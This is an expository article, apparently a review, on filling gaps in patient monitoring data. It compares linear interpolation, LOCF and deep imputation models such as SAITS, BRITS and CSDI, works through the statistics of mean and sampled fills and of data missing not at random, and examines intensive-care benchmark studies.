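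Retraining on local data is the usual remedy, but a hospital may not have enough data. Le Naour and colleagues compared models trained separately for each of 33 data sets, from fields such as climate, energy and traffic, with two *foundation models* applied without retraining. TabPFN-TS, a foundation model trained on artificial tables of numbers, had the lowest average error, at 0.293, against 0.386 for SAITS. It also did better than the other foundation model, MoTM, which Le Naour and two of the co-authors had helped develop. BRITS and CSDI sometimes did worse than repeating an earlier value, which the team attributes to overfitting, especially where training data were scarce. These results may not hold for patient data, because traffic counts have regular rhythms that a patient's blood pressure after surgery may lack.

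In live filling, the readings after the gap don't exist yet, so the backward half of BRITS has no later data to use. SAITS and CSDI can run with the gap at the end of the recording, but they are then forecasting, and developers need to train and test them for that. Tashiro and colleagues trained and tested CSDI for forecasting on data such as electricity use and road traffic. It was competitive with specialised forecasting models, but its lead was smaller than in filling gaps.

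### The methods side by side

No method is best on every data set. Kazijevs and Samad found no overall winner on five health data sets, and neither did Du and colleagues in the 34,804 experiments of *TSI-Bench*. Hiding more data can also increase the same model's error much more on one data set than on another. As the hidden share grew from 10% to 90%, CSDI's MAE rose from 0.54 to 4.49 on Italian air-quality data, but only from 0.22 to 0.48 on the intensive care records of Tashiro and colleagues.

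Computing time differs more predictably. In *TSI-Bench*, CSDI took 418 seconds to fill the gaps in one air-quality data set, BRITS took 17 seconds, and DLinear, a very simple trained model, took 0.17 seconds. A researcher analysing last month's recordings can easily wait seven minutes, but that delay could be a problem on a live display, particularly if the software has to draw many samples for each patient and repeat the work whenever a new reading arrives.

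If a model fills a gap by sampling, two clinicians who open the same chart may see different values there unless the software stores the fill or uses the same random numbers each time. Some designs combine linear interpolation with a learned model. CAIR, for example, interpolates first and then refines the line with a trained model.

In the table, "as a forecast" means that live use requires training and testing on gaps at the end of a recording.

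| Method | Inputs | Live use | Transparency | Computing cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | The readings on either side of the gap | No | Anyone can check it by hand | Negligible | Misses any transient inside the gap |
| LOCF | The last reading | Yes | Anyone can check it by hand | Negligible | Presents an old value as current |
| BRITS | All signals, before and after | Forward half only | Low | Moderate; slow on long recordings | Errors build up across a long gap |
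| SAITS | All signals, whole recording | As a forecast | Low | Many parameters, but fast to train | Poor fills for gap patterns absent from training |
| GP-VAE | All signals, whole recording | As a forecast | Low; meaning of the latent state disputed | Slow to train | Smooths away short events |
| US-GAN | All signals, plus labels in training | As a forecast | Low | Moderate, but training may fail | Realistic fill that doesn't match the patient |
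| CSDI | All signals, whole recording | As a forecast, if fast enough | Low; fill varies between draws | Highest | Unstable when few measured values remain |

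## Why a filled value can look right and be wrong

Suppose a finger probe shows an oxygen saturation of 96%, loses contact, and shows 96% again when the signal returns. Suppose also that in 95% of such gaps the saturation stayed at 96%, while in the other 5% it fell to 85%, low enough to need attention, and recovered before the probe regained contact. A real gap covers many readings, and the saturation could change in many ways during it, but this simplified case, with one missing value and two possible answers, shows how a sound method can produce a wrong fill.

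Two gaps can have the same readings on either side but different missing values. A method that uses only those readings can't tell the gaps apart, so it will make mistakes. The kind of mistake depends on the score its developers chose to minimise.

### The fill with the smallest squared error

Let X be the missing value and Y everything the software has to work with, here the two readings of 96%. Write m for the conditional mean, E[X | Y], and v for the conditional variance, E[(X − m)² | Y]. If the software fills the gap with a number c, the expected squared error is

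E[(X − c)² | Y] = E[(X − m)² | Y] + 2(m − c) E[X − m | Y] + (m − c)² = v + (m − c)²

The middle term is zero because X equals m on average. The last term is never negative, so the error is smallest when c = m. In the example, m is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 85 = 95.45%, and v is 121 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 5.75, so the RMSE is 2.4 percentage points.

In this example, no patient ever had a saturation of 95.45%. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) describes the same effect in image restoration. The fill with the smallest squared error is the average of all the pictures that could explain the data, and an average of sharp pictures is usually blurred.

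Averaging also flattens an event whose timing is uncertain. Suppose every 40-minute gap contained a two-minute fall to 85%, but nothing in the recording indicated when. Each minute would have roughly a 5% chance of lying within the fall, so the mean fill would again be about 95.45% throughout and wouldn't show the fall, even though every gap contained one.

Training on absolute error doesn't help, because it pushes a model to predict the conditional median, which here is 96%. Both of SAITS's losses are absolute errors, so a perfectly trained SAITS would fill this gap exactly as linear interpolation does.

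### A random draw looks real but doubles the squared error

A generative model such as CSDI can instead draw a value S at random from the conditional distribution. If the model has learned that distribution correctly, S has the same mean m and variance v as the true value. Given Y, it is also independent of the true value, because the software knows nothing more about what happened. So

E[(X − S)² | Y] = E[(X − m)² | Y] + E[(S − m)² | Y] − 2E[(X − m)(S − m) | Y] = v + v − 0 = 2v

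The squared error doubles, and the RMSE rises by a factor of √2, from 2.4 to 3.4. Out of 2,000 gaps, 100 hide a fall. On average the draws also show 100 falls, but nearly all of them are in the wrong gaps:

| Fill | RMSE | MAE | Real falls shown | Falls invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (96%) | 2.46 | 0.55 | 0 of 100 | 0 in 1,900 quiet gaps |
| Conditional mean (95.45%) | 2.40 | 1.05 | 0 of 100 | 0 in 1,900 quiet gaps |
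| Random draw | 3.39 | 1.05 | 5 of 100 | 95 in 1,900 quiet gaps |

These are the results of a model that has the 5% exactly right. More training data or a larger network wouldn't improve them, because Y doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

The draws would still pass any test of realism. Blau and Michaeli define realism by how often the best possible judge could tell restored examples from real ones. If the two sets have the same distribution, the judge does no better than chance, and a cardiologist would do no better with well-generated ECGs. This definition doesn't compare a restored example with its original, so, as Blau and Michaeli point out, an algorithm could achieve perfect realism by returning real pictures that have nothing to do with the original. In the oxygen example, even the straight line is convincing. The best judge would be right only 52.5%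 of the time, because most of the real gaps also contain 96%.

Realistic fills don't always double the squared error. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) proves that realistic fills with a smaller error often exist when the recording holds partial information about the missing value. In the oxygen example it holds none. The result also requires only that the fills look realistic as a collection. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) sets the stricter condition that the fills have the right distribution for each particular set of observations. It proves that perfectly realistic fills then have at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem, measured by the statistical spread of the errors. The experiments used images, including some with missing regions, but the theorem isn't specific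 to images.

Random draws are useful for describing a group. A hospital that wanted to know how often saturation falls during gaps would get 5% from the draws and zero from the mean fill. Grzesiak, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?*, simulated 5,000 pairs of values and hid about half of the values of one variable. Filling with the predicted mean gave an RMSE of 0.60, and random draws gave 0.84, about 1.4 times as high, as expected. But when they used the filled data to estimate a regression coefficient whose true value was 1, the mean fills gave about 1.5 and the draws gave 1.01, so the method with the lower RMSE distorted the estimate more. A single draw is still not useful to a nurse who wants to know what happened to one patient.

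### When falls interrupt the signal

So far we have assumed that the gaps are a representative sample of the patient's time. That is doubtful for pulse oximeters, because they need pulsing blood in the finger. Karlsson, Olsson Lindstrand and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal intervention improves pulse oximetry accuracy in critically ill patients*, screened 420 intensive care patients and found a weak or undetectable pulse signal in 66. In the 46 they studied, the oximeter read on average 4.1 percentage points higher than arterial blood samples, though part of this difference may be an artefact of readings close to the 100% ceiling. After 15 minutes with a heating pad on the wrist and forearm, the average difference was zero. The study shows that poor circulation, which is common in the sickest patients, makes readings both harder to obtain and less accurate. It doesn't show that low saturation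 causes dropouts, because the patients all had normal or near-normal oxygen levels. The fetal-sheep experiment is stronger evidence that a shortage of oxygen can itself interrupt a signal.

Now suppose the probe drops out five times as often during a fall. Take 10,000 stretches of monitoring that start and end at 96%, 500 of which contain a fall. If the probe fails in 2% of the quiet stretches and 10% of those with a fall, it leaves gaps in 190 quiet stretches and 50 with a fall. Of the 240 stretches with gaps, 50 contain a fall, or 21%. Of the 9,760 visible stretches, 450 contain a fall, or 4.6%.

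A model learns from the visible stretches, so it still estimates the chance of a fall in a gap at about 5%. Its mean fill is about 95.5%, while the true mean over the gaps is 93.7%. Its RMSE on the real gaps is 4.8, about twice the value a masking test on the visible stretches would give. Random draws are now wrong even for the gaps as a group, because they show a fall in 5% of gaps when 21% actually contain one.

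Yang, Suen and Chen (2025), in *Masking criteria for selecting an imputation model*, prove the general result for tests that hide one value at a time. The model that scores best on squared error fills in the mean of the values the device recorded in otherwise similar cases, and the model that scores best on absolute error fills in their median. This is the right target only if, given the rest of the visible record, whether a value is missing is unrelated to its size. Otherwise, improving a model's score can move its filled values closer to the wrong target.

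Sim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Pattern Recognized Diffusion Imputation Model for Missing Not At Random*, tested two diffusion models on values they had deliberately hidden and on values that were originally missing. The better model had an RMSE of 0.20 on the hidden values and 1.06 on the originally missing ones, about five times as much. That ratio depends on the data and wouldn't carry over to an oximeter. The usual test scores only hidden values, so it would have given only the 0.20.

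### Why the recording can't settle the matter

A larger archive of recordings might seem to be the answer. But the same counts are compatible with a quite different explanation, in which the probe fails for reasons that have nothing to do with saturation:

| | Probe fails five times as often during falls | Probe failure unrelated to falls |
|---|---|---|
| Visible stretches without a fall | 9,310 | 9,310 |
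| Visible stretches with a fall | 450 | 450 |
| Gaps | 240 | 240 |
| Falls hidden in the gaps | 50 | 11 |

The explanations differ only in the last row, which nobody can see, so no statistical test on the first three rows can favour one over the other. Ten times as many recordings would not help, because they would multiply every row by ten.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that this is always possible. Any model of incomplete data splits into two factors:

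p(visible values, gap pattern) × p(hidden values | visible values, gap pattern)

The data provide information only about the first factor. An analyst can take any MNAR model, keep its first factor, and replace the second with p(hidden values | visible values), which leaves out the gap pattern. The resulting MAR model fits the recordings exactly as well but generally predicts different hidden values. *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) states that even unlimited sampling would recover only the distribution of the observed data.

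Some researchers have looked for conditions that narrow the possibilities. *Identifiable Generative Models for Missing Not at Random Data Imputation* (2021) proves that a generative model can recover the true parameters of MNAR data under certain assumptions about the model and how the data arose. The proof is useful if there are independent grounds for those assumptions. Otherwise, uncertainty about the parameters becomes uncertainty about the assumptions. *Boosting prediction with data missing not at random* (2025) notes the same problem with instrumental variables, which are extra variables that must satisfy certain independence conditions. Suitable ones are hard to find, and the observed data alone can't confirm that they meet the conditions.

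Sim and colleagues' model fills the gaps, trains a second network to predict from the completed data which entries were missing, and uses that network to steer the next round of fills. This lowered the error on the originally missing values by 13% compared with the other diffusion model. But the second network learns what missing values look like from the first network's fills. If those filled values include too few falls, neither network has measured falls from inside the gaps to correct them.

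### What could settle it

Only information from outside the recording can show what the gaps contain. In the oxygen example, staff might recover the true saturation for 48 of the 240 gaps, chosen at random. They would expect about ten falls if the probe fails five times as often during falls, and about two if failure is unrelated to falls. Statisticians call this kind of follow-up double sampling. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) proposes it for health records, using telephone interviews or manual chart reviews to obtain the missing outcomes for a subsample of patients.

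For a monitor, the obvious independent source is a second sensor, provided it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Another oximeter may not be independent enough. *Inconsistent Pulse Oximetry Signal in Multiple Sites* (Taha, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports a case suggesting that difficulty getting a signal at several body sites can be an early sign of severe fluid loss. In Karlsson and colleagues' patients, the pulse signal at the earlobe was also typically below the manufacturer's threshold. An arterial blood sample avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the pulse in the skin, but nobody can take one every minute.

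If a lost wireless connection caused a gap, readings retrieved from the device's memory can fill it, as they did for some of the patients at home after oesophageal surgery. But if the probe slipped off or couldn't find a pulse, the device had no readings to store. Logging the cause of each gap would at least distinguish these cases. *Continuous remote monitoring of postoperative vital signs with the Biobeat patch* did not monitor data transfer, and offers only speculation about whether the sensor, the signal-quality algorithm, the battery or the network had lost the readings.

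Where no such information exists, an analyst can vary the assumption and see when the decision changes. This is a sensitivity analysis. If the probe fails k times as often during a fall, the share of gaps that hide one is

q = 0.05k / (0.05k + 0.95)

The chance of a missed fall is 5% for k = 1, just under 10% for k = 2, 21% for k = 5 and 34% for k = 10. If k is even slightly more than 2, a ward that wants to check any patient with at least a 10% chance of a missed fall would need to check after every such gap. To justify skipping the check, the ward would need evidence that k is smaller than that. The mean fill would not drop below 90% until k reached about 23, so an alarm set at 90% and applied to the filled values would not sound under almost any plausible assumption about k.

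### Four failures

A fill from either a learned model or linear interpolation may *erase a real event*. In the oxygen example, the line and the mean fill erase every fall, and a random draw erases 95% of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who introduced CAIR in *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine*, found that every method they examined reverted to a nearly flat fill once a long gap spanned a large rise or fall. Erasure can also make a trace look cleaner while reducing its diagnostic value. Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee (2026), in *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals*, warn that a model that cleans up a heart-sound recording may remove part of the murmur along with the noise.

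A filled gap may show an event that never happened. Masking tests on glucose recordings have found spurious fluctuations as well as missing peaks. Linear interpolation can't create a false event between two correct, normal readings, but it can when the reading after the gap is false. For example, if oxygen saturation is 96% before a 40-minute gap and the probe's first reading afterwards is a spurious 85%, interpolation produces a steady decline with about 18 minutes below 90%.

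Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Cohen and colleagues use the term when a restored image contains realistic detail that the original lacked. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) instead compares a fill with a reference data set, and counts it as a hallucination if it is improbable given the data or breaks the usual relations between signals. Under the second definition, none of the 95 invented falls might count as hallucinations, because falls of this kind do occur in the data, while a correct reconstruction of a very unusual event might count as one. This definition may help find faulty outputs, but for the patient it matters only whether the fill matches what really happened.

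A learned model may *pull a patient's filled values towards the population's pattern*. Suppose a patient has sleep apnoea, and 40% of their overnight gaps hide a fall in oxygen saturation. The best mean fill for this patient is 91.6%, but a model that has learned the ward's rate of 5%, and can't recognise that this patient is different, will return 95.45%. The risk is greatest for rare conditions. Bao and colleagues note that PTB-XL, a widely used public collection of 21,799 ECG recordings, has only 73 labelled with atrial flutter. Huang and colleagues saw an extreme case in long gaps, which GP-VAE and an older recurrent model, M-RNN, filled with a constant taken from the training set. Linear interpolation avoids this problem because it uses no other patient's data.

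Finally, later software may *treat filled values as measurements*. This is as likely with linear interpolation as with a learned model. Suppose a monitor records a patient's oxygen saturation once a minute for eight hours of a 12-hour night and loses the other four. The patient spent 24 minutes below 90%, which is 5% of the measured time. If software fills the missing hours with 96% and doesn't mark the filled values, the next program will calculate 3.3%. It will also count 720 readings instead of 480, so any confidence interval based on that count will be too narrow.

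Some designs already use filled data to compute summaries. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) evaluates the SensorFM model partly by how well its reconstructions improve daily summary statistics from incomplete wearable data. The resulting summary may well be closer to the truth than one from the incomplete record, but readers need to know how much of the day was reconstructed. CAIR uses a provenance code inside the network to mark which values it filled. A chart or data export could mark them too.

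### A straight line is an assumption too

Linear interpolation also makes an assumption about the gap, although it can seem neutral because it adds so little. In the oxygen example, it treats the probability of a hidden fall as zero, which is further from the truth than the model's 5%. When falls interrupt the signal and 21% of gaps hide one, linear interpolation has an RMSE of 5.0, compared with 4.8 for the model's mean fill. The better argument for interpolation is that anyone can see what it assumes. A clinician who knows that the software joined two readings also knows that it had no information about the time between them, whereas a detailed curve may suggest that it did.

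Advocates of learned models have a stronger argument, which is that the software often does have information about the gap. All the results above depend on Y, and a second signal adds to Y. Suppose that heart rate jumps during 80% of falls and in only 5% of quiet gaps, and that the ECG electrodes stay on while the oximeter is off. A jump then raises the chance of a fall from 5% to 46%, and the absence of a jump lowers it to 1%. The RMSE of the mean fill drops from 2.4 to 2.0. Random draws show 37 of the 100 real falls instead of 5, and invent 63 instead of 95. This improvement is real because the extra signal was measured during the gap. Even so, the mean fill after a jump is 91%, which is above an alarm limit of 90%, so the 46% probability of a fall would be far more useful to a nurse than the fill.

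Results from wearables suggest that giving a model other signals can help substantially. When Huang and colleagues gave CAIR only the signal with the gap, it was less accurate than linear interpolation on heart rate and breathing rate at every gap length they tested. When it also received signals such as steps, sleep state and stress, its error was 20% to 34% below that of the best classical method for heart rate, and 15% to 28% below for breathing rate. For glucose, the same signals made no difference beyond chance. The team explains that activity drives heart rate and breathing from outside, while most of what can be predicted about glucose can be predicted from its own recent values.

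When a model fills a gap using another signal, noise in that signal can create false features in the filled values. *Vib2ECG* (2026) tested models that reconstruct an ECG from chest vibrations, and counted how often the output contained hallucinations. The rate varied from day to day, and the researchers attributed the days with higher rates mainly to noise such as body movements, coughing and talking.

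The companion signal also has to keep recording during the gap, and a watch that comes off the wrist loses every signal at once. *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data* (2026) points out that the usual tests of BRITS and SAITS implicitly assume that signals fail independently. The SensorFM evaluation removes all signals together for 10, 30 or 60 minutes in some tests, and removes only selected signals in others. When every signal is missing, a learned model has only the readings on either side of the gap and what it has learned from other days and other people.

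## Tests that hide known values: vital signs of hospital patients

Several teams have measured how far off filled values usually are by hiding recorded vital signs of hospital patients and filling them in again. Linear interpolation did better on a surgical ward and in one of two large intensive care studies published in 2026, while a learned model did slightly better in the other. These results conflict less than they appear to, and much of the disagreement comes from how each team made its gaps.

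### Gaps of up to an hour on a surgical ward

Van Rossum and colleagues ran what they believe was the first such test on wireless ward sensors. They compared five ways of filling their 313,740 artificial gaps: linear interpolation, a spline, LOCF, the average of the hour before the gap, and a regression model that draws on similar stretches from similar patients. They did not test a neural network. Linear interpolation had the lowest median error for every vital sign:

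| Vital sign | Line, 5-minute gap | Line, 60-minute gap | Worst method, 60-minute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.5 (spline) |
| Breathing rate (breaths per minute) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.9 (spline) |
| SpO2 (percentage points) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 (spline) |
| Armpit temperature (°C) | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.31 (average of the hour before) |

The errors varied widely between windows and were larger in patients with more worrying vital signs. Errors for heart rate and breathing rate were highest in the tenth of windows with the highest averages, and errors for SpO2 were highest in the tenth with the lowest. With every method, errors were also largest in the windows where the signal fluctuated most.

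The test was also easier for interpolation than these figures suggest. Before hiding any values, the team smoothed the recordings with a four-minute median filter, which replaces each value with the median of the values around it. A one-minute fall in saturation disappears from the reference values, so no method was penalized for missing it, and a two-minute fall shrinks by about half.

The team then measured how filling the gaps would affect an early warning score, which assigns points to each vital sign based on how far it is from normal. They scored the average of a two-hour window before and after filling. Depending on the method and the length of the gap, the points changed in 1% to 2% of cases for heart rate and temperature, 2% to 7% for breathing rate and 2% to 8% for SpO2. Increases were about as common as decreases.

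A two-hour average can hide brief errors, though. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 90 for the whole two hours except for ten minutes at 130, and the gap covers those ten minutes. The true average is 93, and the average after interpolation is 90. Both score zero points because the normal band runs from 51 to 100, so the test would record no error. A nurse who had taken the pulse during those ten minutes would have given it three points.

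At almost every gap length, interpolation and the regression model gave a more accurate two-hour average and slope than omitting the missing minutes. Filling the gap with the average of the previous hour made both estimates worse than omission at every length. The spline and LOCF, which is common in early warning software, made them worse for the longest gaps.

Van Rossum and colleagues recommend linear interpolation for retrospective use. They suggest that interpolation could fill gaps of up to an hour for a patient who has been stable for two days and is about to go home, but only short gaps for someone who has just left intensive care. These limits are clinical judgements that the study did not test. The study included only 52 patients, all from one hospital, so the regression model had little training data.

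### Hourly values in intensive care

Poette, Mouysset and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care*. Their data covered the first 48 hours of 26,167 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from one US hospital. They took the hourly median of heart rate, breathing rate, SpO2 and mean blood pressure.

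The team trained SAITS, BRITS, US-GAN and GP-VAE on recordings in which they had hidden 30% of the values at random. They then tested these networks and several simpler methods on three kinds of gap. One kind was scattered at random. Another removed all four signals for one to three hours, as happens when a patient leaves the unit for a scan. The last removed a single signal for four hours, as when a finger probe slips. The table gives the MAE in standard deviations of each signal for linear interpolation and the two best networks:

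| Gap | Linear interpolation | SAITS | US-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hours | 0.445 | 0.430 | 0.433 |
| All signals, 1 hour | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.433 |
| All signals, 2 hours | 0.475 | 0.462 | 0.483 |
| All signals, 3 hours | 0.460 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| Breathing rate only, 4 hours | 0.570 | 0.499 | 0.537 |
| Heart rate only, 4 hours | 0.306 | 0.297 | 0.413 |
| Mean blood pressure only, 4 hours | 0.541 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
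| SpO2 only, 4 hours | 0.538 | 0.552 | 0.523 |

SAITS was more accurate than linear interpolation in seven of the eight tests and less accurate for SpO2. Its advantage was usually tiny, about 0.2 beats per minute for heart rate. BRITS was less accurate than interpolation in all eight tests and less accurate than LOCF in six, so using a learned model does not guarantee even a modest gain.

Poette and colleagues suggest that linear interpolation did so well because the four signals were only weakly correlated with one another, while each was strongly correlated with its own recent past. Heart rates three hours apart still had a correlation of at least 0.8. A model gains little from using other signals if they carry little information about the missing one.

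The team also converted the blood pressure errors into mmHg. With random gaps, the MAE was 6.64 mmHg for SAITS and 7.26 mmHg for interpolation. The difference was largest when blood pressure alone was missing for four hours, with an MAE of 6.97 mmHg for SAITS and 7.90 mmHg for interpolation. SAITS was better by less than 1 mmHg in every test, which is probably too little to affect a treatment decision.

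Poette and colleagues conclude that testing on random gaps underestimates the error, and that lengthening a block of missing data by even one hour raises the error disproportionately. The effect is much weaker in their blood pressure results. Interpolation had a mean absolute error of 7.17 mmHg for one-hour blocks, 7.47 for two-hour blocks and 7.69 for three-hour blocks, and the error for random gaps fell within that range. For four-hour blocks, the error was only 9% higher than for random gaps.

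### Very low and very high blood pressure

The errors grew much more at the extremes. These are the RMSEs in mmHg:

| Method | All random gaps | True pressure below 65 | True pressure above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 10.1 | 16.5 | 17.3 |
| SAITS | 9.2 | 15.2 | 16.7 |

A mean pressure of 65 mmHg is a common treatment target in intensive care. An error of 16 mmHg could make a pressure of 55, which needs immediate attention, appear as an unremarkable 71.

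Poette and colleagues' results contradict the claim in their discussion that linear interpolation had a stable error distribution "even at physiological outliers". Interpolation's RMSE was 63% higher than its overall value when the pressure was below 65, and 71% higher when it was above 100. For SAITS, the increases were 65% and 81%. Interpolation's error grew slightly less in proportion, but interpolation was still less accurate than SAITS at both extremes.

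Even these figures may be only a rough guide. The team reports that 1.4% of the hidden pressures were below 65, but a quarter of all the pressures in their data were 68 or lower, so the share below 65 should be much larger. The threshold or the count may be misreported.

The data also contained few true emergencies. To remove faulty readings, the team discarded every value more than three standard deviations from the mean, which left a lowest SpO2 of 88% and a highest heart rate of 143. The test therefore provides no evidence on how any method would handle a saturation of 80%. Using hourly medians removed further events, since a 20-minute fall in blood pressure can leave the median for that hour unchanged.

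### Gaps that copy the pattern of real ones

Poette and colleagues designed their gaps by hand after looking at the real ones. Giesa, Zhumagambetov and colleagues instead used a statistical model that learns from the records how long gaps last and which signals disappear together (*Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness*, 2026).

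They used three data sets: hourly intensive care records from Boston (MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the collection that Poette's team used), intensive care records from Bern at 20-minute intervals, and records made during surgery in Berlin at 10-minute intervals. In each they followed heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, SpO2 and breathing rate. At any moment each signal is either present (0) or missing (1), which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible states. In state 00000 the device recorded all five signals, and in state 01100 both blood pressures are missing.

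The model is a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The team estimated these probabilities by counting. If n_ij is the number of times that state j followed state i in the real records, then

P(next state is j | present state is i) = n_ij / Σ_k n_ik

Suppose the state 01100 (blood pressures missing) occurred 1,000 times and was followed by 00000 (nothing missing) 700 times. The estimated probability of moving from the first state to the second is then 0.7. To make gaps in a complete recording, the software draws a starting state according to how common each state is. It then draws the next state from the estimated probabilities and repeats this step until the end of the recording. Finally, it hides the values that those states mark as missing.

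The hospitals had quite different patterns of missing data. In Berlin, both blood pressures were missing at 17% of time points while everything else was present. In Bern, breathing rate alone was missing at 23%. Judging by the published frequencies, blood pressure gaps in Berlin typically lasted one or two ten-minute steps, whereas breathing rate gaps in Bern lasted about five 20-minute steps. The study's "realistic" gaps can therefore be very short, which suits interpolation.

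A Markov chain also does not account for how long a gap has lasted, so the chance that a signal returns at the next step is the same after ten minutes as after two hours. Real gaps often have a mixture of causes, such as a brief loss of contact or a long trip to the operating theatre, and such a chain will tend to produce too few very long gaps. Giesa's team acknowledges that a more complex chain could capture further patterns.

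### The best method depends on which methods are allowed

Giesa and colleagues compared 20 methods, from simple averages to autoencoders (networks that compress a recording and reconstruct it). Some methods used values from both sides of the gap, as retrospective filling allows, and others used only past values, as live filling requires. The errors below are RMSEs as a percentage of the patient's own average, over all five signals. For a patient with an average heart rate of 85, an error of 10% is 8.5 beats per minute.

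| Method | Values used | Boston | Bern | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | Both sides | 10.6 | 17.8 | 12.5 |
| Two-way autoencoder | Both sides | 10.8 | 18.7 | 13.0 |
| LOCF | Past only | 11.9 | 17.1 | 14.2 |
| One-way autoencoder | Past only | 11.8 | 23.8 | 13.9 |
| MICE with earlier values | Past only | 9.3 | 17.3 | 11.8 |

Among the methods that use values from both sides of a gap, linear interpolation had the lowest error in all three hospitals, though the two-way autoencoder's error was always close. For live use, LOCF was best in Bern. In Boston and Berlin, the best method was a version of MICE, the established regression method, that the team had extended to include each patient's earlier values.

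The table shows that a live method had a lower error than linear interpolation in every hospital, although interpolation performed best on realistic gaps according to the abstract. Researchers can also use a live method after the signal has returned. In Boston, the extended MICE came closer than interpolation to the individual values but distorted the relations between the signals more, with an error of 12.7% in reproducing how they move together, compared with 6.6% for interpolation. This would matter for software that checks for a falling blood pressure and a rising heart rate at the same time.

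LOCF beat interpolation in Bern, which is odd because interpolation uses the reading after a gap as well as the one before it. Faulty readings may be responsible. If the first reading after a gap is far too high, interpolation pulls all the filled values towards it, while LOCF ignores it. The team's cleaning rules allowed breathing rates of up to 300 a minute, and interpolation's RMSE for breathing rate in Bern was 28.5, three times its MAE.

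### Why random gaps favour learned models

The ranking reversed when Giesa and colleagues scattered the missing values at random. Measured as MAE, again as a percentage of the patient's average, the errors were:

| Method, random gaps | Boston | Bern | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 2.1 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Two-way autoencoder | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

SAITS and BRITS, which the team tried only in supplementary experiments, also did better with random gaps than with realistic ones.

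Giesa and colleagues suggest that errors are lower with random gaps because random deletion separates signals that normally go missing together. A monitor obtains systolic and diastolic pressure from the same measurement, and in all three hospitals the two were always missing at the same time. In Berlin, blood pressure was missing 24% of the time, so if each value is deleted independently, the other remains in 76% of cases and a trained model can use it to estimate the missing one, which is impossible in a real gap. For systolic pressure, the team reports errors of 0.6%, 1.8% and 5.5% with random gaps in Boston, Bern and Berlin, compared with 9.9%, 10.2% and 12.6% with realistic ones.

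This explanation is convincing in principle but can't account for all of the difference. The correlation between the two pressures was weakest in Boston, at 0.55, and strongest in Berlin, at 0.78. If the models had relied mainly on the partner value, the error with random gaps should have been largest in Boston, but it was smallest there. A correlation of 0.55 also means that diastolic pressure explains only about 30% of the variation in systolic pressure, far too little to account for an error as low as 0.6%. Random gaps must have helped in other ways, for instance by leaving more measured values close to each missing one.

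*Closing Gaps* (Turubayev, Shopova and colleagues, 2024), a separate benchmark, found the same weakness when it tested 15 methods on hourly vital signs from three intensive care collections, one of them covering 208 US hospitals. With random gaps, the paper's own attention-based model had a mean absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for GRU-D, an older recurrent network. In a "blackout", where every signal is missing at once, the attention model's error rose to 0.20 while GRU-D's stayed at 0.18, so the newer model's advantage had depended on having readings from other signals.

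### Predicting death and delirium

Filled-in data might be inaccurate but still good enough for their purpose. To examine this, Giesa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict death in hospital from the first 12 hours of intensive care in Boston and Bern, and delirium after surgery from the first 90 minutes of the operation in Berlin. They gave it either the complete data or data filled by one of four methods.

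The measure of prediction quality was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With complete data, the AUROC was 0.75 for death in Bern and 0.63 for delirium in Berlin. The filled data gave slightly lower values, and no filling method was clearly best.

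Another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more sensitive when few patients have the outcome. On this measure, interpolation scored 0.27 in Boston and the two-way autoencoder scored 0.14. In Bern, LOCF scored 0.23 and the one-way autoencoder scored 0.21. Both Bern scores had margins of error of about 0.10, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

These results justify using a simple fill for this kind of model, but they are weak evidence that the choice of fill doesn't matter clinically. A prediction of death uses half a day of data, so missing a 20-minute fall in blood pressure may barely change it. Delirium is so hard to predict, even from complete data, that a poor fill can reduce accuracy only a little. Giesa and colleagues note that low blood pressure would have been a more useful outcome to predict, because staff can act on it.

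### Why the two intensive care studies disagree

The results of Poette's and Giesa's teams look like a contradiction. But SAITS beat interpolation by 12% at most in the first study, and interpolation beat the two-way autoencoder by 2% to 5% in the second. Several differences in design could produce a swing of that size:

| | Poette and colleagues | Giesa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between values | 1 hour | 1 hour, 20 minutes or 10 minutes |
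| Blood pressure | Mean only | Systolic and diastolic |
| Gaps in the test | Random, all signals for 1–3 hours, one signal for 4 hours | Drawn from a Markov chain fitted to each hospital |
| Main learned models | SAITS, US-GAN, BRITS, GP-VAE | The team's own autoencoders and some earlier designs |
| Training | Recover true values hidden at random | Reproduce recordings with gaps already filled by LOCF |

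The sampling interval is probably not the main reason. Readings taken closer together favour linear interpolation, but it also outperformed the autoencoder on Giesa's hourly data from Boston.

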